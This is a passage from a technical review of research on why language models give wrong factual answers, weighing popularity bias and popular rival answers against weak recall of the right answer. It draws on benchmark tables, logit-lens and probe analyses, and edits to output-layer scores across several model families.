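| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
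| GPT-5.2, low effort | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 37.2% |

Between 36 and 80% of each model's errors came on questions where it had answered both factual questions correctly. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the worst error rate was 3.4%, so their main difficulty was recalling the decisive fact rather than making the comparison.

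However, yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. A model that knows one of the two facts and guesses the other at random should guess right about as often as wrong, and each right guess will make it seem to know both facts. If errors on the main question are equally common after right and wrong guesses, luck could explain about 125 of the 159 errors that GPT-5.2 made at high effort despite getting both facts right. For Gemini at low effort, it could explain only about 16 of 57 such errors.

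This calculation probably exaggerates the role of luck. One question in each pair has the answer "yes" and the other "no", so a model that is unsure of both facts and says "no" to both always gets one right. The calculation counts this as an unlucky guess and assumes a matching lucky one that never happens. For Claude at high effort, it gives 98 lucky errors when there were only 66 errors to explain, so the assumption of random guessing must be wrong there. The evidence for errors on known facts is clearest for Gemini, although Gemini also helped write the questions.

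### Famous rivals led to fewer errors

In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. If fame crowded out known answers, they should have made more. GPT-5.2 at high effort was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. For Claude at low effort, the figures were 17.4% and 34.2%. Questions that included one of the most famous 1% of scientists were also easier than the rest.

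This is probably because models know more about famous people and can rule them out. It is easy to reject Einstein if the question describes someone who never won a Nobel Prize, but harder to reject an obscure chemist based on where that chemist studied. Results on the separate factual questions support this. When a model got only one of them right, it made more errors if it had missed the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist. GPT-5.2 at high effort had an error rate of 46% in those cases and 32% when it had missed the fact about the right scientist.

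Fame may therefore make a model more likely to produce a name while also giving it more reasons to reject that name. The published comparison by fame cannot show which effect is stronger when the model has both facts right, because it includes questions for which the model got one or both wrong. A choice between two names also gives the model a reason to examine the wrong one, whereas on an open question it may produce the famous name without checking it.

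### Changing only the wrong options

Famous and obscure scientists differ in many ways, so a cleaner test keeps the question and the right answer the same and changes only the wrong options. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. GPT-4o suggested 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers chose three based on their Wikipedia page views. The table gives accuracy on 874 questions that require several steps.

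| Model | Wrong options chosen at random | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options made almost no difference to the four small models or helped them slightly. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name with little connection to the question may be easier to eliminate than a less famous but more plausible one.

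The paper nevertheless concludes that models systematically favour popular options. Its main evidence includes the finding that DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose popular wrong options 66% of the time when every wrong option was more popular than the right one. But the model's overall error rate was about 69% in all three columns, so the popular options did not cause more mistakes. Correcting for popularity also raised accuracy by up to 54 points, but always picking the least popular option would have scored 100% on this version of the test.

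Abdallah and colleagues also tried to separate bias from ignorance. Five small models first answered the questions without options. They then chose from options in which every wrong answer was more popular than the right one, and picked the right one for only 52% of the questions they had already answered correctly. The popular wrong options seem to have crowded out known answers, but the models may instead have had trouble with multiple choice. Gemma's multiple-choice accuracy was 33.5% on the questions it had already answered correctly and 33.6% on all questions, so knowing the answer did not help it choose. The comparison also needs a control in which the same known questions have wrong options that are less popular.

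In the same study, models correctly answered about 29% of the questions they had missed with popular wrong options when those options were replaced with less popular ones. If a model's accuracy was nearly the same on both versions, about as many of its answers must have changed from right to wrong. Replacing the options can cause such changes regardless of their popularity.

The stronger models' results are better evidence for an effect of popularity. Claude's accuracy was 8.6 points lower with popular wrong options than with less popular ones, and Gemini's was 9.2 points lower. A popular wrong answer can displace the right one only if the model knows the right one, so a larger effect in more knowledgeable models makes sense. But the researchers did not check which of these answers Claude and Gemini knew, and the popular and less popular options also differed in other ways.

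### General fame and specific associations

The effect of general fame is thus small or inconsistent, but a wrong answer can also be strongly associated with something in the question. When the question is about the capital of Washington state, Seattle is a strong rival to Olympia because people often mention Seattle and the state together. Seattle is just as famous when the question is about the capital of Oregon, but it is not a tempting answer.

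*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* favours this version of crowding out. The ten questions answered incorrectly in all eight settings are about where scientists studied, which awards they received and what positions they held. The researchers suggest that a common association between a person and an award or institution can override the decisive fact in the question.

The researchers' mathematical model assumes that the wording of a question can make any association at most B times stronger or weaker. If the wrong association is more than B² times as common in the training data as the right one, it wins even when the wording favours the right answer as much as possible. With B = 3, a wrong association more than nine times as common would be enough. The model also assumes that a strong association leads to its answer at least as reliably as a weaker one. The researchers could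 not test the prediction directly because they had no access to the companies' training data.

In Ni and colleagues' figures for films and songs, few wrong answers co-occurred with the film or song more often than the right answer did. This seems to count against this version too, but counting only documents that mention the whole entity can miss the association that matters. For example, few documents are likely to mention both the Volvo B58 and BMW, but many mention "B58" and BMW. A better count would include parts of the entity's name and other words in the question. Researchers would then have to restrict the comparison to facts the model has learned, or measure how far the wrong answer leads at the model's output layer.

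Popular misconceptions are a special case. People often write the wrong answer to the same question the model receives, so that answer can be strongly associated with the question even if the answer is not otherwise well known.

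## Inside the network, does a popular rival win or is the right answer too weak?

If a popular rival is crowding out the right answer, weakening the rival inside the network should correct the mistake, whereas a right answer that is too weak must itself be strengthened. Ruscio and Thompson tried both changes at the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each token. They studied the first token of each answer, where the model starts to write one name rather than another.

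### How the output layer picks a token

The output layer holds a fixed list of numbers, or *vector*, for every token in the vocabulary. It scores a token by multiplying the token's vector by the final hidden state, number by number, and adding up the results. If h is the final hidden state and w_v is the vector for token v, the score, or *logit*, is:

$$z_v = h \cdot w_v$$

A lead of one point makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Let a be the first token of the right answer, and let b be its strongest rival, the highest-scoring other token that contains a letter or digit. The margin is:

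$$M = z_a - z_b$$

When the margin is negative, the model starts to write something else, and Ruscio and Thompson count the question as a failure.

Some tokens score well whatever the question is. To separate this general preference from the effect of a particular question, the researchers averaged the final hidden states for all their questions. With h̄ as the average, the margin has two parts:

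$$M = \underbrace{\bar{h}\cdot(w_a - w_b)}_{\text{average preference}} + \underbrace{(h-\bar{h})\cdot(w_a - w_b)}_{\text{specific to the question}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers for the capital of Washington state, treating each name as one token:

| Part of the score | Olympia | Seattle | Olympia's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average preference | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Specific to the question | 5 | 4 | +1 |
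| Total | 8 | 9 | −1 |

The part of the score specific to the question is one point higher for Olympia, but the model's average preference adds two points to Seattle's score relative to Olympia's, so Seattle wins by one. Removing the average preference would correct this mistake. It would not help if Seattle's lead came from a strong association with Washington, because that association would appear in the question-specific part of the score.

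### Finding the right answer in the middle layers

The researchers tested each model on 500 PopQA questions. They began with eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and later added five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion. The first eight models failed on 358 to 426 questions.

For each failure, the researchers looked for the right token in the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. They compared it with up to eight decoys, the first tokens of answers to other questions about the same relation. The right token counted as readable if its best score across these layers was higher than every decoy's best score.

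They read the layers with the logit lens, a tuned version of it, and a trained probe. The tuned version first translates each layer's hidden state into the form that the last layer normally produces. They trained the probe on up to 1,500 other questions to tell right tokens from decoys. As a control, they trained an identical probe with a randomly chosen candidate labelled as the right one.

| Reader | Failures with a readable right token, eight models | Five Qwen3 models |
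|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% | 26.8–33.4% |
| Tuned version | 33.3–42.5% | 33.6–40.7% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% | 25.1–27.7% |
| Control with random labels | 10.0–14.9% | 11.5–13.5% |

The control was right roughly 11% of the time, the rate expected from picking one of nine candidates at random. The trained probe did 14 to 21 percentage points better in each of the eight models. But the three methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and only 10 to 16% of failures were readable by all three.

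This is weaker evidence of knowledge than a high K. The decoys were not the model's own mistakes, so "Olympia" could count as readable if it outscored Albany and Salem, even if it did not outscore Seattle. The control also cannot show whether the trained probe merely favours common answers, because a probe trained on random labels cannot learn that preference.

### The preference for common tokens

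In the eight models, the average preference favoured the rival in 67 to 82% of failures. The rival's average advantage was 1.1 to 2.0 points, enough to make it roughly three to eight times as probable as the right answer before the question had any specific effect. Computing the average preference from failures alone or from unrelated Wikipedia text gave similar results.

This seems to support crowding out, but the rival is by definition the token with the highest total score. Tokens that win tend to do well on both parts of the score, so the average preference should favour the rival more than half the time even if that preference rarely causes errors. The published figures cover only failures, so a better test would compare them with the average preference for the strongest rival on questions the model gets right.

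The average preference is partly a preference for common tokens. Its correlation with the logarithm of token frequency was 0.50 to 0.57, so frequency accounts for about a quarter to a third of its variation. The preference may begin early in the network, since *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the first layers' predictions as depending on token frequency.

To test whether frequency causes the errors, Ruscio and Thompson looked for a direction in the hidden state that raises common tokens and lowers rare ones. They added up the vectors of all tokens, weighting each by how far its log frequency f_v lies above or below the average:

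$$r \propto \sum_{v} (f_v - \bar{f})\, w_v$$

They then removed the frequency direction from the final hidden state. This improved the margin by 1.07 points more than a random change of the same size in Qwen2.5-3B, and by 0.29 points more in Mistral-7B. But the right token became the top-ranked token in only 1.7 to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1% for random changes. In the Qwen3 models, removing the direction did no better than a random change.

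A general preference for common tokens therefore explains few of these errors. They could still come from the rest of the average preference, which the researchers did not remove, or from a rival answer with a specific link to the question. Token frequency also differs from an entity's popularity. "San" is a common token because it begins many names, including those of obscure places.

### Raising the right answer and lowering the rival

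The most striking results come from editing the scores directly. The researchers measured a token's *support*, which is how far the final hidden state points in the direction of that token's vector. They then tried two edits on every failure:

- They set the right token's support to the median level for right tokens on questions that the model answered correctly.
- They set the rival's support to the median level for the strongest rival on those same questions.

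| Edit | Right token comes first, eight models | Five Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the right token | 83.0–92.2% | 47.0–85.4% |
| Lower the rival | 2.6–7.6% | 1.2–5.9% |
| Do both | 85.6–96.7% | 67.3–91.5% |
| Random change as large as raising the right token | 0.0–0.6% | 0.0–0.8% |

The right answer usually appears to be too weak, and the rival seldom appears to be the problem, but the two edits behind this comparison are not equivalent. Raising the right token's score moves it past every competitor at once, while lowering the rival's score removes only one competitor. For example, if Seattle scores 9, Tacoma 8.5 and the right answer, Olympia, 8, lowering Seattle to 7 puts Tacoma first, while raising Olympia to 10 puts it first.

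Raising the right token to this level will also usually make it win whether or not the model knows the fact, because the level is a typical winning score, taken from questions on which the right token won. The researchers changed the hidden state in random directions as a control, but they did not raise a decoy to the same level. If a decoy also came first about 90% of the time, the edit's success would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

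The results also depend on the level chosen. When the researchers used the lower quartile instead of the median, raising the right token repaired 32 to 82% of failures and lowering the rival repaired 4 to 10%. With the upper quartile, raising the right token repaired 94 to 98% and lowering the rival repaired 0.5 to 4%. Lowering the rival did poorly at every level, so removing a single competitor clearly doesn't repair most of these failures. But several competitors together could still crowd out the right answer.

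Ruscio and Thompson caution that the edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, and that it shows more support would be enough to change the first token, not that weak support caused the error. To compare the explanations fairly, researchers would have to change both scores by the same amount, lower all the plausible rivals together, and repeat the edit with wrong answers.

### Rivals that stay ahead

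The failures that survive the edit provide a better measure of strong rivals. Token vectors overlap, so raising the right token can also raise its rival. Let π_a be the right token's support before the edit, T its support afterwards, and u_a the right token's vector scaled to length 1. The rival's remaining lead is:

$$e = \underbrace{z_b + (T-\pi_a)\,(u_a\cdot w_b)}_{\text{rival after the edit}} - \underbrace{T\,\lVert w_a\rVert}_{\text{right token after the edit}}$$

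In the Washington example, suppose Olympia's vector has length 1, so its support equals its score of 8, and each point added to Olympia's score adds 0.2 to Seattle's. If the usual level for a right answer is 9, Olympia rises to 9 and Seattle to 9.2, so Seattle still wins. If the usual level is 10, Olympia rises to 10 and Seattle to 9.4, so Olympia wins.

The rival stayed ahead in 7 to 16% of failures in the eight models. In the Qwen3 family, the share was 51% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest, although it did not fall with every increase in model size. In these cases, the rival could beat even a typical right answer. The shares only approximate how often a rival crowds out the right answer, because a right token with an unusually short vector also scores low after the edit, and a weaker rival could still have caused some of the other errors.

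Failures with a readable right answer are the relevant ones for hidden knowledge, and they were harder to repair. Ruscio and Thompson matched readable failures with unreadable ones that had similar margins. Raising the right token repaired fewer of the readable failures, by 7 to 16 percentage points in the eight models and 8 to 31 in the Qwen3 models. In the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the rival stayed ahead in 50% of readable failures and 20% of unreadable ones.

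Part of this difference arises because the edit raised the readable right tokens less, since they started closer to the target level, even though they had a similar margin to make up. The rivals' own support did not clearly differ between the two groups. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that strong rivals matter more when the model has some knowledge of the answer.

An earlier version of the paper divided models into those limited by weak right answers and those limited by strong rivals. It reported that raising the right token's score almost never fixed Qwen2.5-3B's failures. But the code had normalised the final hidden state twice, so the top token in the reconstructed scores matched that model's actual first choice only 16% of the time. With corrected code and new prompts, raising the right token's score fixed 90.7% of the model's failures, and the researchers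 withdrew the division.

The correction also changed their earlier claim that the right answer gains support in the network's late layers. Some results for the eight models, including the matched comparison, remain provisional because the code linked records by question text and a few questions appear more than once. The Qwen3 runs do not have this problem.

The study does not break down its results by entity popularity, even in the appendices, although PopQA includes page views. It therefore cannot show whether rivals stay ahead more often when they are famous, or whether right answers are weaker when the subject is obscure.

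### From the first token to the whole answer

When Ruscio and Thompson boosted the right first token and let the eight models finish their answers, 30.5 to 38.0% of the answers were correct, a much smaller share than began with the right token. About 2 to 5% of the failures were already correct but worded differently, so the real improvement is slightly smaller.

The published counts imply that the models complete the answer correctly 76 to 88% of the time when they choose the right first token without help, compared with at most 45% after the edit. A model that starts with "Adam" because of the edit may then name the wrong Adam. Many of the first tokens that the edit corrects probably belong to facts the model never learned.

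Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the right answer as text, without changing the network. They tested 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions, excluding one-token answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but this hint corrected a similar share of them. It corrected 40 to 50% of errors in all but the three weakest models, where the share was as low as a fifth.

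The cue worked best when the model already ranked the right token near the top. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when that token ranked second to fifth, and less than a third when the token ranked below the top thousand.

A first token is also a clue, since someone who knows that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues gave four models the right first token and, separately, a wrong one that began the same type of answer and was about as probable. They used only questions for which the right token was not among the model's own likely choices. The models continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one for 60 to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

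That is good evidence that the models recognise some right answers they would not have started to write, but the effect is modest. A model would get the same result if it recognised the right start for 20 to 33% of the questions and guessed on the rest.

The same experiments contain evidence for both explanations. A wrong cue changed the models' answers about as often as a right one, so their original answers were not firmly fixed. But Sok and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-8B complete an answer from each of 36 possible first characters and then choose among the results. Two-thirds of the questions had a correct candidate, but this helped little because the model was usually more confident when continuing from its own wrong first character than from the right one. A wrong answer can therefore win even when the right answer's first character is also supplied. This is consistent with a popular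 rival crowding out the right answer, but the test did not measure whether the winning answers were popular.

### Probability split between wordings

A right answer can also lose because the model divides its probability between different ways of writing it. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted answer. In one example, where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the total was about 0.50, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.115 for "St" and 0.131 for "C". Greedy decoding picked "Mos", which begins "Moscow", because its probability of 0.312 was the highest of any single token.

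In nine instruction-tuned models, acceptable first tokens of the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2 in 16 to 47% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. This share rose with model size in both the Qwen and Llama families. It may overstate hidden knowledge, because in about 80% of these cases the model began with an acceptable first token and then went wrong. For example, if the right answer is Adam Smith and the model says "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer, although much of it may be for Adam Levine. Text matching may also have marked some correct answers as wrong.

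The clearer cases, in which the model chose a different first token, made up 3 to 10% of all wrong answers. In one Qwen model, Yeom and colleagues compared these cases with correct answers that also had a total of at least 0.2. The most probable single wording of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 when the model was wrong and 0.78 when it was right.

The right answer's probability was split between wordings most often in small models and in models without instruction tuning. In large instruction-tuned models, it was usually concentrated on one wording, but a wrong token had an even higher probability. The average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in models without instruction tuning. A rival's strength thus depends on the final stage of training as well as on how often the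 rival appears in the training text.

### The same fact with a different prompt

Changing only the layout of a prompt can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Ruscio and Thompson asked each question in four formats, for example with "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:". For 18 to 45 questions in each of the eight models, the model produced the correct answer in one format but ranked a different token first in another. The subject's popularity, the training data and the possible rivals are the same in both formats. Rarity or a strong rival may make a fact fragile, but neither can explain on its own why one format works and the other fails.

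The researchers then copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, three quarters of the way through the network, and ran the remaining layers. The right token came first in 56 to 89% of cases. When they copied the hidden state from a successful prompt about a different fact, the right token came first in 0 to 12%.

The researchers also copied the outputs of particular components. Each layer has an *attention* block, which moves information between tokens, and an *MLP* block, which processes each token separately. Copying only the late MLP outputs put the right token first in 50 to 90% of cases, and copying only the late attention outputs did so in 24 to 64%. Copying both kinds of output from the middle layers did so in 39 to 74%, so the useful information does not come from the late layers alone.

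*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports a weaker version of this result. Copying from a correct run of the same prompt repaired 8 of 24 errors, compared with 6 of 48 when the correct run came from a different prompt. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

These transfers show that the network's state late in the calculation can carry the right answer, and that a small change of format can remove it. They can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the copied state replaces everything at that position and may strengthen the right answer, weaken the rival, or both.

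### Do late layers suppress right answers?

When an answer is readable in a model's middle layers but missing from its output, this suggests that later layers suppress it. The clearest examples come from tasks other than recalling facts. When models counted the letters in words in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), parts of the last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B reduced the probability of the right count. The final attention block alone removed about 9% of the total probability.

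*In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on a classification task with misleading examples in the prompt. The logit lens found the right label almost every time in layers 9 to 11 of 16, but never by layer 14. Without the misleading examples, the figure still fell to 49%, so the examples caused only part of the decline. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that stopping at a middle layer improved accuracy when the prompt contained harmful context. A plain factual question has no misleading or harmful context for the late layers to act on.

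Late suppression can also be useful. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that when a model lists several answers to one question, its late layers suppress the subject's name and the answers already given. In other cases, an answer may fall behind only because the network promotes another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that late MLP blocks, which were expected to suppress the incorrect answer in a task about time preferences, mainly promoted the correct one.

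For factual questions, the evidence is mostly indirect. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added either the right or a wrong one-token answer to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. After a wrong answer, the late layers of LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B gave that answer about 11.5 times the probability of the right one. This may only mean that the models conformed to the token they had just received, and Marín notes that a test with random tokens would be needed to tell. Copying hidden states one layer at a time did not identify a layer responsible for the effect in the two models where this method worked properly.

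Other studies find that information fades towards the output, but they do not show that anything suppresses the right answer. In *DRIFT* (2026), a detector of wrong answers worked best at about layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and gradually got worse after that. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) gave models prompts about the atomic numbers of chemical elements. The prompts did not ask for an element's group in the periodic table, but a probe could read it from the middle layers, and much less accurately from later ones. Middle layers may therefore contain many facts related to a subject, and later layers may drop those that the next token does not require. A right answer that is readable in the middle layers could be one of these many associations and never have been selected as the answer to the question.

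*The Alignment Paradox* found little hidden knowledge behind confident mistakes. When Mistral-7B gave a wrong answer with a probability of at least 95%, the logit lens ranked the right token first in about 4% of cases, compared with 94% for equally confident correct answers. Linear probes on the middle layers found no trace of the right token either. The results don't show that the right token was ever ahead, although the paper describes it as suppressed. The top token was barely ahead until the last 15% of layers, where its lead grew quickly for both right and wrong answers.

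These results conflict less with Ruscio and Thompson than they seem to. Confident mistakes made up only about 11% of the wrong answers from the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, and ranking first among all tokens is much harder than ranking above eight decoys. But the results fit poorly with the crowding-out explanation, which predicts that a strong rival will often beat an answer the model has learned by a wide margin.

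A wide margin may not reflect the training text. Instruction tuning increased Mistral-7B's confident mistakes from 97 to 1,366 on the same 22,267 questions. Among the PopQA questions, confident mistakes were most common for entities with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views, which suggests that many are guesses about fairly obscure subjects.
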